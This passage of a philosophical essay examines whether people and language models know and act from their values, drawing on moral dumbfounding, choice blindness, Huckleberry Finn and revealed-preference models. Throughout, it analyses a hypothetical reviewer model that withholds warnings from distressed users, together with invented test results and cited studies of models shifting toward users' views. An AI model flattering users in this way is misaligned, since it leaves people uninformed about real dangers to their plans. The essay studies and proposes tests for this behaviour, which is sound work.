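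Someone who regularly judges an act to be worse because it uses a person's death as a means has a value, and many people seem to have this one without being able to put it into words. The 81 per cent figure doesn't show that people reasoned from the principle about actions and omissions when they made their ratings. They may have worked it out only when the researchers asked for an explanation, and Cushman and colleagues say their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at confirming it.

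But someone who can't explain one judgement can still know some of her values. Someone who can't explain her ratings of Evan and Dennis surely knows that she thinks killing is bad and saving five lives is good. She just can't identify a finer principle about when a death counts more heavily.

### Moral dumbfounding

Jonathan Haidt claims that people often go on condemning an act after losing every argument for condemning it. Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) named the phenomenon in *Moral dumbfounding*. In their best-known story, siblings Julie and Mark sleep together once while travelling. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer played devil's advocate with 31 undergraduates, answering their objections by pointing out that no harm had been done. At the start 20 per cent thought the act was acceptable, and by the end only 32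 per cent did. Many of those who still condemned it said they could not explain why. Haidt told Sommers (2005) in an interview that knowing something is wrong and explaining why are "completely separate processes".

In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) reply that people do have reasons, but that the interview discourages people from giving them. The researchers first asked 24 students to rate how believable they found the story, from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep the secret (83), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that nobody close to them would suffer (20).

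Royzman and colleagues then ran a version of the original interview with 28 students, and 21 condemned the act. After hearing the case against their reasons, none of the 21 changed their verdict, and most gave up reasons they had offered earlier. Fifteen at some point chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong. By the usual criteria these students were dumbfounded, but all 21 still expected bad consequences for the siblings or people close to them. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most explained that they had felt pressed to drop the subject of harm or had thought they were supposed to assume there was none.

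In a final study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who condemned the act without having a reason to. Of 53 students, 14 both believed that the act was harmless and agreed that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 had still said that the act was not OK. In interviews, one of them withdrew the verdict, another gave up the principle about harm, and a third said he had only been reporting what society thinks. The fourth was the only one of the 53 students who was truly dumbfounded.

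These samples are small, but so was Haidt's, and *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), a doctoral thesis, notes that his was the only study to provide direct evidence for dumbfounding. Royzman and colleagues make a good case that many subjects who sounded dumbfounded had reasons they weren't voicing. It is less clear that those reasons led to their verdicts, because Royzman's group accepts that people who think an act is wrong tend to infer that it must be harmful. Some students may therefore have expected harm because they already disapproved.

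Cushman and colleagues have a different objection to Haidt's method. A student who says only that siblings shouldn't sleep together has stated the principle that her judgement follows. Asking her to defend it is like asking why a harmful action is worse than a harmful omission, which many people who rely on the distinction could not answer. She can know perfectly well that she holds a value without having any further argument for it.

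### Defending a position one did not take

People can also misremember their own moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a paper survey of moral opinions on a clipboard. One statement was about whether governments should be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism. When the respondents turned the page, a hidden patch of glue reversed two of the statements but left their ratings in place, so someone who had agreed with a statement now seemed to have agreed with its opposite. The experimenters then asked them to read out and explain some of their answers. Sixty-nine per cent missed at least one of the two reversals, and people often argued fluently for the opposite of the opinion they had just given. Hall and Johansson call this kind of failure *choice blindness*.

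These people may have had moral values even though they were willing to defend whatever was on the page, because both sides of a contested question usually appeal to things that most people care about. A woman who first supports surveillance and then argues against it may value both security and privacy throughout. She has lost track of which she weighed more heavily, or perhaps never had a settled view. The experiment shows that people can sincerely and coherently explain their moral opinions without describing anything that led to those opinions. It is much weaker evidence that someone could be persuaded she had always been indifferent to cruelty.

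### How people might come to know their values

Philosophers disagree about how people know their own minds, and their accounts make different predictions about where self-knowledge of values should fail.

**Inner sense.** John Locke thought that the mind perceives its own operations by something like a sense, and David Armstrong later described introspection as one part of the brain scanning another. If values are open to such a sense, people should detect them without studying their own conduct, and should usually be more accurate than observers who lack that access. The Bellows experiment is a problem for this view, but defenders can say that the sense detects beliefs, desires and feelings, not what causes what. They can explain the ratings of Evan and Dennis similarly, by saying that people know their verdicts without being aware of the rule that produces them, just as they know what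 they want to say without being aware of the rules of grammar. But a value is a standing tendency, so a scan of someone's present state might reveal no more of it than a pang of guilt or a stored thought about what matters.

Peter Carruthers argues in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) that people learn about their own attitudes with the same faculty they use to interpret everyone else. They have more evidence about themselves, including inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings, but they still have to interpret it, and they do so too quickly to notice. His view is broader than Cassam's because it covers attitudes generally, not only values and character. If he is right, people should know their values best when they have plenty of representative evidence, and should go wrong when the evidence is misleading. This view predicts choice blindness, since the survey page gives people false evidence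 of their own opinions. It also predicts that a friend may sometimes know a person's values better than the person does, because the friend has seen her behave on many occasions and has less reason to interpret that behaviour kindly.

**Transparency.** Gareth Evans observed that people who are asked whether they think there will be a third world war think about the world, not about their own minds. Similarly, someone might answer "do I value honesty?" by considering whether honesty is worth valuing. Alex Byrne, in *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018), treats this as an inference from a fact about the world to a fact about oneself. For desires, the rule is roughly that if doing something is a desirable option, one should believe that one wants to do it. This usually gives the right answer because people tend to want what they regard as desirable.

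On this account, people should be good at reporting what they think worthwhile and worse at reporting how strongly it moves them. For example, a flatterer may sincerely say that he values honesty. If valuing something is judging it good, as Watson thought, he is right about himself. If valuing honesty is a standing tendency to give it weight when deciding what to do, he may be wrong, and he will not discover his mistake by considering how good honesty is.

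Richard Moran gives transparency a different role. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), he argues that a person who considers whether something is worth believing or pursuing is often making up her mind rather than discovering what she already thinks. An avowal, a statement of one's attitude made from this point of view, can therefore be partly a commitment as well as a report. If a woman says "I value honesty" and lies to a friend the next day, her report may have been false, or she may have broken a real commitment. If she becomes more honest because she said it, the commitment has helped make the report true. In that case, she didn't learn about her value by detecting something that was already there, as many philosophers think introspection requires.

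Moran contrasts avowal with what a person learns about herself only from evidence. A patient may accept her analyst's word that she feels betrayed without being able to see anyone's conduct as a betrayal. She then knows about her attitude only as she might know about someone else's. A person could likewise learn from a record of her conduct that she gives great weight to status, a value she may not endorse.

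No single account fits all the experiments well. Inference explains people's mistakes in the stocking and survey experiments, while transparency explains why people can say immediately that they value honesty, without recalling honest acts. People may well use both methods, and if so, inner sense may only supply some of the feelings they interpret.

### How much access is enough

People therefore know their own values only partly. They can usually name the broad considerations they care about and can state some of the principles that shape their judgements. They are poor at saying how much weight they give each consideration or which one moved them on a given occasion. Much of what they do know probably comes from interpreting evidence or thinking about what is worthwhile, rather than from introspecting on a standing tendency.

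Whether acting from a value plausibly requires knowing it depends on how much the agent must know. If she only has to know broadly that she cares about people's lives, most people pass, and none of the experiments counts against the requirement. But she could have learned this without introspection, so the sceptic could not fail a model merely because it can't introspect. If she has to know the particular principle she is following, people who condemn Evan's act more than Dennis's would usually fail, even though their ratings follow a principle as much as the ratings of people who condemn actions more than omissions. If she has to know that the value moved her this time, the man who gave to his colleague's appeal fails even if generosity moved him, because he couldn't rule out embarrassment. It would be strange to conclude from this that he wasn't acting from generosity.

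The judgements about physical contact give a defender of the knowledge requirement a better argument. Some people realized they had treated pushing a man as worse than dropping him with a lever, and then rejected the distinction. One admitted being misled because pulling a line had felt less active than pushing a man, a view that was "hard to justify now". It seems wrong to say that this person had been acting on a value. A defender could argue that knowledge matters because only someone who knows what moves her can tell her values from her biases.

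But in this case the distinction seems to count as a bias because the subject rejects it, not because she was unaware of it earlier. People who could not explain their ratings of Evan and Dennis were also unaware of the principle behind them, and some of them would probably endorse it if someone pointed it out, as many philosophers do when they defend the doctrine of double effect. If endorsement is what separates a value from a bias, it may be enough that a person would endorse the principle on learning of it, and she can meet that condition before she knows anything about the principle.

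## Acting from a value without knowing that one does

A person can follow a principle before she knows that she holds it. Philosophers have argued for fifty years about whether her actions then have moral worth, meaning whether she deserves credit for them, using one episode in Mark Twain's *Huckleberry Finn*. They disagree about how an agent must be connected to the features that make an action right, so their dispute also suggests what to look for in a machine.

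### Huck and Jim

Huck, a white boy who has run away from his violent father, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* (Clarke, 2020) describes how Huck's crisis of conscience begins when Jim says he will soon be free and means to buy his wife and children out of slavery or have an abolitionist steal them. Huck has grown up among people who think slavery is right, and his conscience torments him for helping Jim run away. He sets off in a canoe to report him, but two armed slave hunters stop him and ask whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them the truth but can't. He says the man is white, then makes up a story about smallpox to keep them away. Afterwards he is sure he has done wrong and that he "hadn't the spunk of a rabbit".

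Jonathan Bennett brought the episode into philosophy in 1974. He read it as a conflict between morality and sympathy, by which he meant any fellow feeling. On his reading, Huck has only the bad morality of his society, and his sympathy for Jim overrides it. Bennett concluded that people should check their principles against their sympathies. He contrasted Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who supposedly kept his sympathies but overrode them, and suffered stomach pains as a result. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, shows that this is bad history. Himmler already had the pains in 1928, and in the speech Bennett quotes, he restricted decency to people of "our own blood". Holton also objects that if Huck acted on a mere feeling, it is hard to see why readers think he is a good boy, since a boy who was only squeamish about arrests might have told the same lie.

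Arpaly answers that Huck responds to a reason. On the journey he keeps noticing things that show Jim is a person just like him, and helping Jim is right because Jim is a person. Harman (2007), in *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly's Unprincipled Virtue*, explains that on this view an agent can respond to the features that make an action right without putting them into words, and even while believing the action is wrong.

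Akrasia is acting against one's judgement of what is best. Most examples involve doing something bad, so Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder call doing right against one's own judgement *inverse akrasia*. People don't earn credit for inverse akrasia alone since, as Holton notes, someone can show it by doing the right thing out of fear or inattention. On Arpaly's view, Huck earns credit because of what moves him.

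Huck does want to do the right thing, which is why he gets into the canoe. He also cares about Jim, and helping Jim is in fact right, although Huck does not see it that way. Philosophers call concern for rightness as such *de dicto*, and concern for the things that in fact make actions right, such as a friend's freedom or a stranger's pain, *de re*. Michael Smith argued in the 1990s that a good person's concern is mostly *de re*. She wants her friends to do well because she cares about them, and wanting it only because it is right would be a kind of fetish. Concern for rightness as such is still useful, because it gives someone who doesn't know what to do a reason to find out and can correct sympathies that extend only to the people she likes. It misleads Huck because the adults around him have taught him that slavery is right.

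Harman recounts another of Arpaly's cases, which supports the argument without relying on Twain. A man entangled with the mob has decided not to call the police, then finds himself calling them. He has slowly been noticing how wrong his complicity is, although he has never told himself so. He is surprised by what he does and thinks it is a mistake. Harman finds it obvious that the man is praiseworthy.

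### Whether Huck is praiseworthy or only excusable

Huck's freedom from blame does not explain why readers praise him. Given his upbringing, he can't be blamed for lacking the belief that he ought to help Jim, or for failing to act on that belief. But the same ignorance would equally excuse a second boy with the same upbringing who turned Jim in, and most readers would still think better of Huck's act. Arpaly suggests that Huck saw something in Jim that the second boy missed. Driver (2003), in her review of Arpaly's *Unprincipled Virtue*, adds that people probably think well of Huck because they suspect he would drop his ignorant views if he lived in modern America.

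Robert Pippin objects, in *Can there be 'unprincipled virtue'?* (2007), that Arpaly mistakes an incomplete and provisional commitment to principles for a response that involves no commitment at all. Huck's promise to Jim may be an example. When they first meet on the run, Huck promises not to tell, and says he will keep his word even if people despise him as an abolitionist. Huck has begun to commit himself to standing by a friend, though he hasn't worked out how that fits with his beliefs about slavery. If so, his conduct is less blind than Arpaly thinks. But Pippin's objection does not show that an agent must know her values to act from them, since she may not yet be able to state a commitment that is still incomplete.

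Another objection is that an agent who doesn't know she is doing right does right by accident. Holton discusses Zoë Johnson King's version, which holds that someone does a thing accidentally if she has no idea that she is doing it. On this view, Huck deserves no credit if he has no idea that he is acting rightly, because people deserve no credit for accidents. Holton offers cycling as a counterexample. To turn left, a cyclist first steers briefly to the right, which makes the bicycle lean into the turn. Children learn to do this without realising it, and most adults would deny that they do it. Yet they don't do it by accident, because they have learned it and do it reliably whenever they need to.

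Paulina Sliwa defends a stricter condition, on which an action has moral worth only if the agent knows that it is right and acts out of that knowledge together with a concern to do right. This rules out lucky guesses, which seems correct, because someone who guesses right about a hard moral question could as easily have guessed wrong. It also rules out Huck, though his defender can say that he was not guessing. His conduct depended on what he had learned about Jim, as the cyclist's depends on what she has learned about balance. In any case, Sliwa's condition requires agents to know that the action is right, but not to know what their own values are.

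### How unaware Huck really is

Holton accepts that someone could act for a moral reason without being aware of doing so. He calls this *moral blindsight*, after the condition in which patients respond to objects they seem unaware of seeing. He doubts that it happens often and denies that Huck is an example.

Holton's evidence comes from Twain's reading tour of 1895 and 1896. Twain introduced the episode as one in which "a sound heart is a safer guide than an ill-trained conscience", and he added lines to the text. In one added line, Huck paddles away, hears Jim praise him and says, "I couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong". On this reading, Huck no longer has a settled judgement to act against. In another added passage, Huck tells his conscience that it would have kept him awake for a week if he *had* given Jim up. Holton infers that Huck's feeling for Jim already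 seems moral to him, because otherwise it could not have troubled his conscience.

Holton gives two general reasons to think moral blindsight is rare. People like to think well of themselves, so someone with good motives will usually notice them. Sympathy also tends to produce moral belief directly, much as seeing something tends to make us believe it is there. A person can override the belief, as she can refuse to trust an optical illusion, but she still feels drawn to it and so feels conflicted.

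Neither reason applies easily to a language model, because fine-tuning can shape what it says about itself, and about right and wrong, separately from what it does. So even if Holton is right about people, moral blindsight could be common in machines. He thinks the cyclist is a poor analogy for Huck, because Huck notices what he is doing, but the cyclist may be a better analogy for language models.

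Clarke doubts that Huck sees Jim as a person at all. In the last part of the novel, Jim is held prisoner in a cabin and would be easy to free. Huck's friend Tom Sawyer wants an escape like those in adventure stories, and Huck goes along with it for three weeks. They fill the cabin with rats and snakes and hide a piece of brass candlestick in Jim's food. When it smashes Jim's teeth, Huck is pleased with how well it worked. Even in the earlier episode, Huck sympathises with the stranger who owns Jim's children rather than with the children. Clarke traces the failure to Huck's decision, after lying to the slave hunters, to stop worrying about right and wrong and "always do whichever come handiest at the time". He concludes that people need conscious moral deliberation to overcome bad moral assumptions.

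Holton sets these chapters aside because he thinks Twain stopped taking care over Huck's psychology in them, and many literary scholars read them as an allegory of race relations after the Civil War. Still, Clarke's argument has the right form. Jim is as much a person in the cabin as he was on the raft, and the main change is that Tom is there with a plan. If Huck's concern for Jim disappears whenever a friend he admires wants something else, then Jim's being a person did not move Huck as strongly as Arpaly supposed. Clarke's conclusion about deliberation is harder to accept without qualification. Deliberation helps an agent extend a sound response to new cases, but it can also lead her to abandon one, as when Huck deliberated on the way to the shore and decided to turn Jim in.

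### How many features, and how often

Arpaly's view needs to be more precise before anyone can test an agent against it. Harman asks how many right-making features an agent must respond to. Olivia has a cookie she doesn't want and gives it to Annabelle because it will make Annabelle happy. Trudy does the same for the same reason, but she is obsessed with Annabelle and would have given her the cookie even if it had meant hurting someone else. Only Olivia deserves praise. If responding to one central feature were enough, Trudy would deserve it too. If an agent had to respond to everything that makes the action right, including the absence of every possible objection, nobody would deserve praise.

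The reply Harman finds most attractive is that Olivia also responds to the absence of any reason against the gift, while Trudy would not care if there were one. But Harman thinks this reply creates a problem in Huck's case, since the full explanation of why it is right to protect Jim includes the reasons against doing so, such as the law, and why they are outweighed. A rough compromise would be to require sensitivity to the main feature and to the more obvious things that would defeat it. That would exclude Trudy and make Huck a partial case, which is perhaps the right result.

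Philosophers also disagree about whether one good act is enough. Ali (2020), in *Manifestations of Virtue*, reports Julia Markovits's example of a fanatical dog-lover who saves a drowning stranger but would have ignored the stranger if his dog had been there. Markovits thinks the rescue has full moral worth, provided the stranger's need moved him on that occasion. Roger Crisp says the same of a malicious gangster who once helps someone out of a sincere wish to help.

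Ali replies that the right thought can lead to the right act in the wrong way. In one example, Alp wants to make you laugh, gets nervous when he notices how badly he wants it, and blurts out a joke he had resolved never to repeat. In another, Caligula tells a joke to make someone laugh because he knows that laughing will cause that person terrible pain. Both act on a desire to amuse, but neither deserves credit for it. Ali concludes that good acts need not come from virtue, but that we cannot explain the motives behind them without mentioning the virtues.

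If Markovits is right, each of the business-plan reviewer's 40 frank replies to distressed users could have moral worth, as long as the user's danger prompted it and the reviewer is the kind of thing that can earn credit. Even so, those replies would not amount to a moral compass, which requires standing tendencies. Similarly, the dog-lover may deserve praise for the rescue even though he can't be relied on to rescue people.

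### Animals as moral subjects

Huck could in principle examine his motives, even if he does it badly, but many animals probably can't. In experiments in the 1960s, some rhesus monkeys went hungry for days rather than pull a chain that gave them food but also gave another monkey an electric shock. The monkeys probably didn't consider whether they ought to be moved by the other's distress.

Mark Rowlands argues in *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012) that animals can act for moral reasons even if they cannot scrutinise their motives. He calls them *moral subjects*, beings that moral reasons can motivate, and distinguishes them from *moral agents*, who are also responsible for what they do. Opponents say that a creature unable to scrutinise its motives has no control over them. Rowlands answers that scrutiny would not obviously help. If a creature's motives simply happen to it, its thoughts about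 those motives may simply happen to it as well, so adding such thoughts does not explain where control comes from. He instead emphasises a reliable mechanism that makes the animal sensitive to features such as another's suffering.

A sceptic could say that the hungry monkey was only protecting itself from the unpleasant sound of the other monkey's cries. To test this, one could see whether it still refused when it could block out the cries but knew that the shocks continued. Rowlands's argument supports the view that an agent can respond to moral reasons without examining them. The support is weaker for machines, because the animals he describes respond through emotions such as compassion, and whether a language model has emotions is an open question.

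### A test for a machine

Arpaly, Markovits and Rowlands all require the right-making feature to make a difference to what the agent does. An experimenter can test this in a machine that produces text. She first changes the right-making feature and holds everything else fixed, including the wording, the instructions and any sign of what the user would like to hear. Then she keeps the feature fixed and changes the rest. A model that responds to the feature should change its answer in the first test and keep it in the second.

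The existing record of the business-plan reviewer can't serve as such an experiment, because its two groups of users differ in more than one way. The distressed users write emotionally, but they also have more to lose, which is a reason to be franker with them. The reviewer was less frank with them, so either the higher stakes didn't influence it or their distress influenced it more.

A better experiment starts from one calm message about a café whose rent will ruin it. The table gives invented results for three possible reviewers. At the start, each warns the user 90 times in 100.

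| Change to the message or instructions | Reviewer that responds to the flaw | Reviewer that seeks approval | Reviewer that follows the usual pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| The rent is lower, so the café is viable | 5 | 10 | 85 |
| The user says she is hoping for good news | 88 | 30 | 45 |
| The company asks for upbeat reviews | 85 | 40 | 60 |
| The plan is in the form of a poem | 88 | 88 | 30 |

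Changing the rent to remove the flaw exposes the pattern-follower, which still warns about it, but not the approval-seeker, which drops the warning because users dislike false alarms as much as they like accurate warnings. Like Kant's grocer, who deals fairly as long as it is profitable, the approval-seeker tells the truth as long as doing so wins approval. It stops only when the user hopes for good news or the company asks for it.

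The cases of Trudy and Caligula suggest two further changes. Suppose the message explains that the café closed last month and that the owner wants help writing to her staff. A reviewer that still warned her about the rent would be like Trudy, responding to one feature and missing whatever defeats it as a reason. Suppose instead that the company sells rescue packages to worried owners. If the reviewer gave fewer warnings when the company stopped selling the packages, it had been telling people the truth as a means to something else.

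One could also add an instruction that calls encouragement "the ethical choice", to test whether the reviewer cares only about doing what is labeled right. If it then dropped its warnings, it would be following the label, as Huck did on his way to the shore. The experimenter should measure what the reviewer does, not how it sounds. Driver points out that some people do horrible things while tormented by them, so moral reasons affect their feelings but not their conduct. A reply that expresses regret about how hard honesty can be but omits the warning has the same defect.

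Chance and the wording of the message both affect the warning rate, so the results need a margin for each. Suppose five paraphrases of the same message produce 90, 86, 94, 70 and 60 warnings in 100 replies. The average is 80, and the variance between them is 208 in squared percentage points. Chance alone would produce a variance of about 16 at that average. Subtracting it leaves 192, and the square root of that is the effect of wording, roughly 14 points. A ten-point change after lowering the rent would therefore show very little, while a change of 85 points would be hard to dismiss. Even a large change can have several explanations that behaviour alone doesn't rule out.

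### What models do when researchers vary the features

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) reports the closest published experiment. The calculation above uses its correction for chance. The researchers put nine frontier models in charge of simulated tasks. In one task, an environmental monitor detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. The researchers raised the harm in five steps, from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school, and wrote each step in five paraphrases that kept every morally relevant fact the same. In another task, an agent decides whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and in a third, whether to answer a direct question about data policy. They ran 10,500 trials for each model.

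Where both choices were defensible, the researchers scored neither as correct. They tested whether a model's choices stayed the same across paraphrases, moved in one direction as the stakes rose, and were not close to 50/50. They also added versions in which everyone affected and everyone in authority favoured one option, and checked whether the model chose it. No model met their standard of coherence in all three tasks, and doing well in one task did not predict doing well in another. At one level of harm, paraphrasing alone changed how often a model chose an action by as much as 99 percentage points.

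Libert and colleagues' results count heavily against ascribing a value to a model from one scenario in one wording. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could affect a model's moral verdicts, and they argue that earlier conclusions about those judgements do not hold up. But Libert and colleagues go too far in concluding that agents built on language models are not yet the kind of thing to which alignment can meaningfully apply. The 99 points are the worst case and do not show how a typical model behaves on a typical task. Both options in these dilemmas were also meant to be defensible, and where two considerations nearly balance, a trivial change can tip the decision even if both carry real weight.

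The requirement about coin tosses raises the question of whether the reviewer's warnings were random. It warned 40 of its 100 distressed users. Each user may have had a 40 per cent chance of being warned, or something about the messages may have reliably determined which users it warned. Sending each message many times would distinguish the two cases. One could hope to find a consideration behind the difference in treatment only in the second case.

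*Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) studies the influence of approval more directly. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, simulated 48,000 conversations with four models about 200 moral dilemmas. In some conversations, the user said early on what she thought she should do. In others, the researchers changed the order of the arguments for and against, spread them over more turns, or inserted remarks about the weather.

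The weather did not affect the models' judgements. When the user stated a view, their judgements moved towards it by up to 6.5 per cent on average, and their supporting arguments changed too. Changing the order had a larger effect, altering the judgement in 13 to 22 per cent of cases, and spreading the arguments over several turns altered it in 10 to 24 per cent. Since reasonable people could disagree about every dilemma, some of these changes may again reflect near ties. The change in supporting arguments is still troubling, because a model that builds the best case for whatever the user already believes gives her reasons that did not produce its advice.

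Remarks about the weather are also easy to ignore. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) describes a finding by Shaw and colleagues (2026) that incidental emotional context could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in cases with little ambiguity. That is closer to the distressed café owner's situation and suggests that an actual reviewer might well treat her differently.

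### Whether something without feelings can value anything

Some philosophers would say that no result of such a test could show that a machine acts from a value. Carissa Véliz argued in 2021 that algorithms are like moral zombies, beings that behave as moral agents do but feel nothing. On her view, one must have felt pain to understand what it is to hurt someone. An algorithm can have a ranked list of items called "values", but she holds that an entity that doesn't feel can't value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons.

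People born without the ability to feel physical pain are a partial counterexample, since they can still refrain from hurting others because of the pain it would cause. Véliz could answer that such people have suffered in other ways and can extend what they know to physical pain. Jen Semler argues against the requirement more generally, on the grounds that moral agency requires abilities such as acting, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding them, none of which depends on conscious experience. Her argument seems most convincing for responding to reasons, which we can test by varying the reasons, and least convincing for understanding, where it is unclear what a being that had never felt anything would be missing.

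The dispute matters more for moral worth than for the existence of a compass. Arpaly gives Huck credit because his act shows concern for Jim, and many people will think that concern has to involve feeling. If so, a machine that feels nothing earns no credit, however well it acts. Yet the café owner's danger could still count in favour of a warning, across many cases and against the user's evident wishes. Such a tendency could guide conduct as a value does. Véliz would refuse to call it a value, but that would not show that the tendency is absent, or that a reviewer with it is no better than one without it.

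### Approval and imitation

Another objection is that language models learn from what people write and which answers people prefer, so they may learn only what people approve of, rather than moral values. But many children learn honesty through praise and blame, and their honesty does not remain a search for praise. The origin of a tendency doesn't settle what it now responds to. The grocer lacks the value because he would cheat if his customers stopped caring, and we can ask whether a trained model would also behave differently without approval. While its weights stay fixed, its replies earn no further reward. If it still tells users what they hope to hear, training has left it sensitive to signs of approval, and varying those signs would reveal this. Training could also have left it sensitive to the truth. Which tendency a model ends up with depends on what the raters rewarded, since people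 approve of different things in different conversations.

Imitation is harder to rule out. Haas and colleagues, who distinguish moral competence from performance, call this difficulty the *facsimile problem*. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* explains that an observer often cannot tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. The problem is serious because models are trained on the standard dilemmas and the commentary on them, so a model that judges Huck kindly may have learned that judgment from philosophers.

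Their remedy is to use cases the training data is unlikely to contain. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, one of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. They also want each case to come in many versions, only some of which differ in morally relevant ways. For example, deceiving one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Joshua May, a philosopher at the university and a co-author, does not think current systems have moral competence but allows that future ones might.

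Zhu and Lazar think that such pessimism rests partly on poor tests. They returned to a set of dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. In a sample of 100, the three leading models covered about 70 per cent of those points when they simply discussed the dilemmas, and 84 to 89 per cent when they wrote lists of their own. Relevant points found only in the models' lists also outnumbered those found only in the philosophers' lists by more than two to one. An open-ended answer that omits a point is therefore poor evidence that the model could not have identified it.

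But small and much weaker models did nearly as well at writing lists. One with eight billion weights covered 86 per cent of the points when it wrote a list and only 54 per cent in its discussion. This suggests that listing moral considerations is easy for any model trained on enough text, and Zhu and Lazar distinguish knowing the considerations from organising them into a reasonable answer. Unlike Huck, who responded to a consideration he could not have listed, a model may list a consideration that has no influence on its advice. One could test this by asking a model for its list and then changing the items one at a time to see which ones alter its advice.

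## Reading values from choices

A model can list a moral consideration that has no influence on its advice, so its choices may be better evidence of its values than the considerations it lists. Economists can't observe a shopper's tastes, so they infer them from what she buys, using an approach Paul Samuelson developed in the 1930s and 1940s. If she regularly takes apples when pears cost the same, she reveals a preference for apples, whatever she says she prefers. An agent's *revealed preferences* are what its choices show it to favour, and its *stated preferences* are what it says it would choose.

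Choices reveal a ranking only if they are consistent with each other. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) sets out the two standard conditions. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, it prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever it prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z. When both conditions hold, an observer can give each outcome a number, its *utility*, such that the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number. But people and language models often choose differently when they face the same options twice, so researchers usually model the probability of each choice.

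### The logistic choice model

A widely used choice model gives each option a score, which is the sum of its features, each multiplied by a weight. The probability of choosing option a over option b depends only on the difference between their scores, D:

D = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D))

Here a₁ is how much of the first feature option a has, b₁ is how much of it option b has, and w₁ is how heavily the feature counts. If the scores are equal, D is 0 and the agent has a 50 per cent chance of choosing each option. If D is 2, it has an 88 per cent chance of choosing option a. D is also the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing a, so an observer can calculate it from how often the agent chooses each option.

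The business-plan reviewer warned 90 of 100 calm users and 40 of 100 distressed ones. Let option a be a warning and option b be encouragement. The odds of a warning are 90 to 10 for calm users and 40 to 60 for distressed users, and their logarithms are about 2.2 and −0.4. Suppose two features matter. For every user, a warning is candid and encouragement isn't, but a warning also hurts users who are already distressed. Only candour applies to calm users, so its weight is about 2.2. For distressed users, 2.2 plus the weight of distress must equal −0.4. Distress therefore has a weight of about −2.6, which means it divides the odds of a warning by about 13.

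With 100 users in each group, chance alone could move that figure by about 0.8 either way, so the effect is clearly real. But the calculation doesn't test the choice model, because two adjustable weights can reproduce almost any pair of warning rates. Testing the model requires a further prediction. For example, if mild distress counts half as much, the reviewer should warn roughly 71 of 100 mildly distressed users.

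The weights have no absolute scale either. A reviewer that cares a lot about candour but chooses erratically can produce the same weights as one that cares less but chooses more consistently. Only the ratios are informative, and here hurting a distressed user counts about 1.2 times as much as candour.

### Two reviewers with the same record

The −2.6 could come from a reviewer that ranks comfort above candour when a user is upset, but it could also come from one that gives comfort no weight. Suppose a reviewer values candour equally with everyone, but 56 of the 100 distressed users send messages that trigger the consoling reply that usually follows such messages in its training text, before the flaw in the plan has any influence. Those replies are errors by the reviewer's own values. It treats the other 44 users as it does calm ones and warns 90 per cent of them, or about 40 people, which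 produces the same record.

The same ambiguity arises with people. One doctor softens a diagnosis because she thinks her patient is better off not hearing the full truth. Another intends to tell her patient the full truth but loses her nerve. They may say the same words, but we would try to change the first doctor's priorities, whereas the second might only need a colleague in the room.

A third possibility is that the reviewer values candour and makes no mistakes in applying it, but wrongly believes that distressed users have already heard the bad news from someone else. Its gentle replies would then come from that false belief.

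Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that the problem is general. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, they treat an agent as a combination of a reward function, which specifies how good each outcome is, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any reward function there is some planner that would turn it into exactly that behaviour.

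Some of these combinations are absurd. One could describe the reviewer as a perfect planner whose only goal is to produce the replies it does produce, as a planner that always picks the worst means to the opposite goal, or as a planner with no goals that outputs those replies regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule these out. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that states it. Once a program describes the reviewer's behaviour, a few more lines turn it into any of these three explanations. An explanation with sensible values and recognisable human-like mistakes probably needs a longer program.

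An observer can still learn what an agent values, given their result, but also needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and cannot get these from the behaviour alone. People often make such assumptions about one another, for example that someone who regrets an outburst did not act on her considered values, or that she chooses better when rested. These assumptions work fairly well among people, who are built alike, but it is unclear which of them apply to a language model.

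### Evidence that narrows the possibilities

The comforting reviewer and the one that errs under pressure should behave differently in new conditions. Suppose the reviewer rereads each draft and checks whether it omits anything the user needs to know. If pressure caused the omissions, its rate of warning distressed users should now rise from 40 towards 90. If it ranks comfort above candour, it should leave its drafts unchanged. The test assumes that rereading removes mistakes, which is plausible, but the reviewer might only find a better way to justify what it left out.

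*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on thousands of dilemmas in which values conflict. Changing how long three of the models could reason before choosing barely changed their priorities. Haste therefore probably doesn't explain those priorities, though a model could repeat the same mistake when it reasons for longer.

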